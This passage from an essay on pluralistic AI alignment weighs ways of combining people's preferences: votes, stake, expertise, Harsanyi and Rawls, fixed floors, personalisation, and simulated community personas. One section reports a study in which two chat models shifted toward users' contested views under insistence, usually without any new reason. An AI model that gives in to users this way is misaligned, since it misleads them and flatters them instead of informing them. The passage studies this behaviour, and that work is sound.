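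Equal votes can also leave the same people losing every time. If the same two communities split 60–40 on ten contested prompts, the larger one wins all ten. Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept majority rule when they have other chances to win.

A second ground for giving people a say is how much they stand to gain or lose. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates a system's "shareholders", who build, sell or use it, from the "stakeholders" whom it affects. Some people belong to both groups, but the worst conflicts arise when the groups are separate. In predictive policing, software directs officers to places with many past arrests, the extra patrols produce more arrests, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. The residents, who have the most at stake, have the least opportunity to correct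 the model.

Stake is a good reason to depart from one person, one vote, but a developer can easily count it twice. Suppose that 90 students each gain 1 point from a shorter answer about university admissions, while 10 students each lose 5 points because it leaves out a grant. A simple vote favours the shorter answer by 90 to 10. Weighting each vote by the points at stake still favours it, by 90 to 50, and is equivalent to comparing average utility. If the developer then multiplies each student's utility by that student's stake, the totals become 90 and 250, and the longer answer wins. Someone may want that result to protect the poorer students, but giving them this extra weight needs a separate argument.

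A group's stake also varies by question. A religious minority has a large stake in how the model describes its faith but no special stake in how the model formats a spreadsheet. One fixed weight would give the group too little influence in the first case or too much in the second. This fits LaCroix's broader hypothesis that alignment gets harder as models become more general and affect more kinds of people. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep negotiating these conflicts because no training method can settle them permanently.

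Expertise justifies extra weight where an answer can be right or wrong. For independent judges whose accuracy is known, the best weights on a yes-or-no question are proportional to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a judge is right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of an amateur who is right 60% of the time, so five such amateurs can't outvote the expert but six can. The formula needs a record of right and wrong answers, which nobody has for questions such as whether a reply about abortion shows enough compassion.

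Expertise can come from social position as well as professional training. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position can give them knowledge that outsiders lack. Wheelchair users may notice a harmful assumption in travel advice that a panel of doctors would miss. To find such harms, a developer needs people from many social positions, but not necessarily in proportion to their shares of the population. A community's most affected members may therefore deserve extra weight for their expertise as well as their stake.

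Protecting vulnerable minorities is a separate reason to give some people more say, because a small group can be well informed, have a lot to lose and still be outvoted. A developer can raise the group's weight, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested for text that disproportionately affects it. But a weight large enough to prevent serious mistreatment may also let the group decide matters that concern others just as much. The extra weight also helps the group's majority more than its dissenters.

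A constraint is often a better way to protect a minority than giving it more say. For example, a rule that the model must not help expose a person's sexuality to a hostile government protects people no matter how many annotators object, and it doesn't give the minority control over unrelated answers. Somebody still has to decide which interests deserve such a rule.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be, but their arguments about distribution support different rules for combining preferences.

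Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, assumed that a person in this position would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise expected utility. A self-interested person would then choose whatever gives the highest average utility. In the A and B example at 60–40, that means always producing Y, which has an expected utility of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the max-min mixture and 0.60 for always producing X.

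Harsanyi also gave an argument that doesn't need the thought experiment. Suppose that each person's preferences, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so equal weights require a further assumption about treating people alike.

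In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls rejected the gamble. His choosers do not know their chances of ending up in any position, and they must live with the result for life. Someone who ended up badly off could not be expected to accept others' gains as compensation. Rawls concluded that inequalities in a society's basic institutions must benefit its worst-off members.

Harsanyi objected with the case of two pneumonia patients and only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. A rule that always favours the worse-off patient would give the drug to the one with cancer. Community C raises the same difficulty, because the max-min policy served this 1% but made everyone else much worse off.

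Rawls said that his principle was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. He applied it to goods such as income and opportunity, and only after equal basic liberties were secured. Max-min training applies a similar principle to people's satisfaction with a model's answers. His argument has little bearing on whether a panicking presenter gets a warm reply, but it is more relevant to a chat model that millions of people use to find out about benefits, schooling or legal rights, because such a model starts to resemble a basic institution.

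Both views are harder to apply when what is distributed is utility, because nobody can observe whether one person's point of utility is worth the same as another's. Suppose the developer has overstated community B's utilities and should halve them, so that B values Y at 0.5 instead of 1. This correction changes no one's choices, but it changes the result under both rules. With a 60–40 split, the averages are now 0.60 for X and 0.56 for Y, so the average rule switches to X, which B likes less. Under the max-min rule, B now looks worse off, so the rule stops mixing in X and always produces Y.

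In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle a disagreement about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Harsanyi thought people can still make rough comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's circumstances with that person's tastes, as they do when deciding who needs a favour most. Rawls avoided part of the problem by comparing people's shares of goods. A developer could similarly check whether each group of students learns from the admissions chatbot about the grants they qualify for. That would be a better test than asking how much each group liked the answer, but this kind of check would be little help for evaluating outputs such as poems.

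### Whether preferences are the right input

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives several reasons not to take people's preferences as given, as we have so far. People can prefer what harms them, out of ignorance, impatience or addiction. They can also have preferences about other people's private lives, or want others to suffer, and counting these preferences gives them a say over how others live.

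Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation. Giving more weight to a deprived community's preferences might then train a model to offer its members only what they have learned to expect.

Aligning a model with what people would want if they were informed and rational would correct for their mistakes but not their malice. Aligning it with their interests would do better, because people disagree less about health, security and education than about what is worth wanting. But a developer who knows people's interests still has to decide how to trade one person's good against another's. Gabriel gives the example of punishing an innocent person to prevent violence, which may serve a society's interests and still be wrong. He concludes that AI should follow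 moral principles, which can take account of rights and fairness.

Gabriel doesn't think developers should choose principles by looking for the true moral theory and building it in. Even if they found it, they couldn't prove it to everyone, since reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. A powerful system built on one moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on people who reject it.

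Gabriel's alternative comes from Rawls's later work. People who disagree about morality in general may still agree on fair principles for a particular subject, each for their own reasons. A believer might hold that a chat model shouldn't mock a faith because the faith is sacred, and an atheist might agree out of respect for the people who hold it. Societies already use shared principles this way. Americans, for example, criticise parole-recommendation software for departing from their ideas of fair trial and punishment. But a society can also widely accept oppressive practices, so Gabriel argues that such agreement needs limits that apply across countries, and he looks to human rights for them.

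Agreement of this kind may cover too little to guide a model on divisive prompts, as was the case with the public constitution in Anthropic's experiment. Gabriel's approach is more convincing for ruling out some answers than for choosing among the rest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are not basic, because people form them from values and reasons in a particular context. An annotator who picks the better reply is usually judging which one better answers the request, not which is better for their own life or for society. A score learned from such choices works well enough for groceries, travel plans or mathematics homework, where people can usually trade cost against quality, but it may fail when a general assistant applies it elsewhere.

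Preferences also change over time. If a user comes to want constant reassurance after months of talking to a chatbot, satisfying the new preference may only reward the system for having created it. But the earlier preference doesn't automatically take priority, because people also change for good reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with the norms of its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and have all relevant stakeholders negotiate those norms. People do something similar when they judge a teacher by standards that parents, pupils and schools can all defend, not just by whether one pupil enjoyed the lesson. On this view, a developer would ask whether each reply to the panicking presenter is honest and useful. Both replies might pass, which would leave the choice of tone to the user.

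Negotiation puts the public's effort into setting standards, which suits a disagreement about what a model is for. But it needs rules about who takes part and what happens if they fail to agree. A company that can launch its product without an agreement has more bargaining power than a community that can only object. Annotators, or a model acting for them, would still have to decide whether particular answers meet the agreed standard.

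### A floor beneath preferences

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) fear that negotiation would legitimize bad values. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the objective, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. A model may not lie to get a better outcome, even to motivate someone to take their medicine. If no helpful answer stays within the limits, the model refuses.

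Above the floor, they welcome pluralism. They think a model should adapt its language and its assumptions about local law, and respect reasonable differences over individualism or economic growth. But they object to the idea that a model should reproduce whatever a population thinks, citing an estimate that 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary to bring up a child properly, and a report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity.

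Other parts of their evidence are weaker. They note that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone can believe this and still hate it, so the figure doesn't show that Europeans want a chatbot to help with bribes. They also acknowledge that leading proposals for pluralistic models already limit what a model may say.

The case for the floor is strongest on questions of fact. A model shouldn't become less accurate about vaccines because a group of annotators rejects them. Kazeev and Phan argue that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than public opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates, and the rule of law against how predictably institutions apply rules.

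Those benchmarks don't settle the moral cases that motivate the proposal. Parents may lawfully use physical punishment at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could describe the evidence of harm accurately and still help a parent use such punishment, lawfully and competently. To refuse, it would have to judge that the child's welfare outweighs the parent's wishes, and none of the four commitments includes that judgement. Kazeev and Phan accept that separate safety rules would still block some lawful but harmful answers, and much of the moral choice therefore lies in those rules.

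Somebody must also interpret the floor. Kazeev and Phan say that competence depends on the user's goal, but advice about schooling could aim at earnings, independence or civic life. They don't require obedience to every unjust law, so somebody has to decide which laws a model may decline to serve. They allow ordinary sales talk but not invented testimonials. They argue that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking for a pitch.

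They recommend publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. Publication makes the floor easier to inspect than a reward model trained on private labels, but it doesn't give the people affected any power to change it. The organisations that write benchmarks also represent the public no better than annotators do. This objection doesn't defeat the case for fixed standards of accuracy and honesty, only the claim that they can replace a political decision.

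### One signal or many

Some of these conflicts would disappear if people didn't have to share a model. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a model tuned to the average user suits no real person particularly well. If 60% of people share the majority taste on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, length and directness, only about 22% share it on all three. Personalisation could serve the rest without making that 22% worse off, and it would respect people's right to decide how a tool talks to them.

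The case for personalisation is strong in matters of style. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised systems on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. These scores measure how well a system predicts what a particular user wrote or chose, not how much the user benefits. In PRISM-X, which asked people directly, individual tuning added only a little to pooled tuning.

The claim that nobody loses also leaves out people who aren't in the conversation. For example, a landlord may be pleased with an advert that subtly discourages families of one religion from applying. Gârbacea accepts this objection and proposes "bounded personalization", which has three rules: style, format and level of expertise may vary freely; value-laden topics need safeguards; and standards for accuracy, safety and harm to third parties must be the same for everyone.

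It's a sensible division, but the boundary is hard to draw. Tone belongs on the freely adjustable list, yet a user's preference for mockery affects the neighbours when the user asks for a speech about them. Someone also has to choose the universal rules, which cover the questions on which people's interests conflict most. Personalisation therefore reduces the number of questions that need a shared answer, but it doesn't show how to choose those answers.

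Flattery can also harm the user. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model which agrees with every user isn't pluralist, even if its answers across all users reflect the full range of opinion. A conservative gets only conservative answers and a socialist only socialist ones, so neither sees that range.

In short scripted conversations with two models, the user first stated a contested view and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Three coders judged that only 18% of Claude's shifts, and 11% of GPT-4o's, rested on a new reason.

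A third of the scripted claims were broadly correct, so some movement toward the user may have been an improvement. The coders also had to count doubtful cases as giving in, which lowers the recorded share of changes based on reasons. Both models are now out of date. Neither had been personalised, so the test shows that ordinary tuning alone can produce a lot of agreement under pressure. A system that also remembers what each user likes to hear would have more information for tailoring its agreement, but the study didn't measure how much worse this makes the problem.

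Gârbacea replies that shared models influence people too, and cites research in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. Many users also don't want to hear only views they share, and a personalised system could learn that preference. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single model is neutral, but it is less helpful for users who do want to hear only views they share. The better safeguard is to let people choose how a model speaks to them while requiring it to mention serious objections and change its position only for a reason.

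Even that requirement involves a choice about whose reasons count. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that one set of coders might accept only published research as a good reason to change position, while another might also accept lived experience or Indigenous knowledge. They suggest reporting how scores vary with the standard used, so that a developer can't present one group's idea of a good reason as neutral.

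### Whether a simulated persona can represent a community

The question of standing is most acute for simulated annotators, because the people they portray may not know the simulations exist. Representing a community can mean making judgements that resemble its members' judgements, or it can mean acting on their behalf, with their permission, and answering to them afterwards. Better data can make a simulation more representative in the first sense, but it doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to be represented.

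In Coyne's terms, a simulated annotator can extend the designers' judgement, and it can give evidence about a community's views if researchers have tested it against real members. But it can't exercise the community's authority, because that depends on who the annotators are, and no member of the community has taken part. A developer who says that a simulated community had its say is misplacing responsibility in the way Coyne describes.

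Personas have limits even as evidence. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible for defining and checking a reference population, not for assuming that a group has one standard viewpoint. A persona called "a devout Muslim woman" encourages that assumption. Real members of the group can object that the portrait is wrong or that they disagree with one another. They can also change their minds, explain themselves or refuse to take part. A persona does these things only if the developer arranges for it.

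*Decentralising LLM Alignment* repeats a warning about "participation-washing", in which a project looks inclusive because communities do cheap or free annotation work, but gives them no real influence over the design. Simulation makes this easier because the developer no longer needs even their work. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes that developers of high-risk systems pay community steering bodies and give affected groups authority over what to test and when a system is safe enough to release. Contracts, procurement rules or regulation would make those powers enforceable.

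The best defence of simulation is that recruitment also leaves people out. PRISM included only English speakers, and Anthropic's constitution exercise screened out people who hadn't followed the news about AI. Some people have no internet access, and others, such as gay people in countries that criminalise them, would be in danger if they answered honestly. Gabriel adds that future generations and animals may have interests that count, and neither can answer a survey. Leaving these groups out of the data isn't neutral, because it gives them no weight.

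This is a good reason to use simulated personas to look for objections, but a much weaker reason to let them vote. A persona might flag an answer that would expose someone's sexuality to their family, and a human reviewer could then confirm the danger without knowing how typical the persona is. A vote needs an accurate estimate of how many people hold a view and how strongly, and there is little to check that estimate against for people nobody can reach.

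A court may appoint a guardian to speak for a child who can't, and it can remove a guardian who neglects their duties to the child. Simulated representation would need similar oversight, such as an organisation that knows the community, can inspect the persona and can correct or withdraw it. For gay people living under a hostile government, that might be a group of exiles. They may have been away for years and may not agree with everyone who stayed, but unlike the persona, they can be asked to justify what they say.
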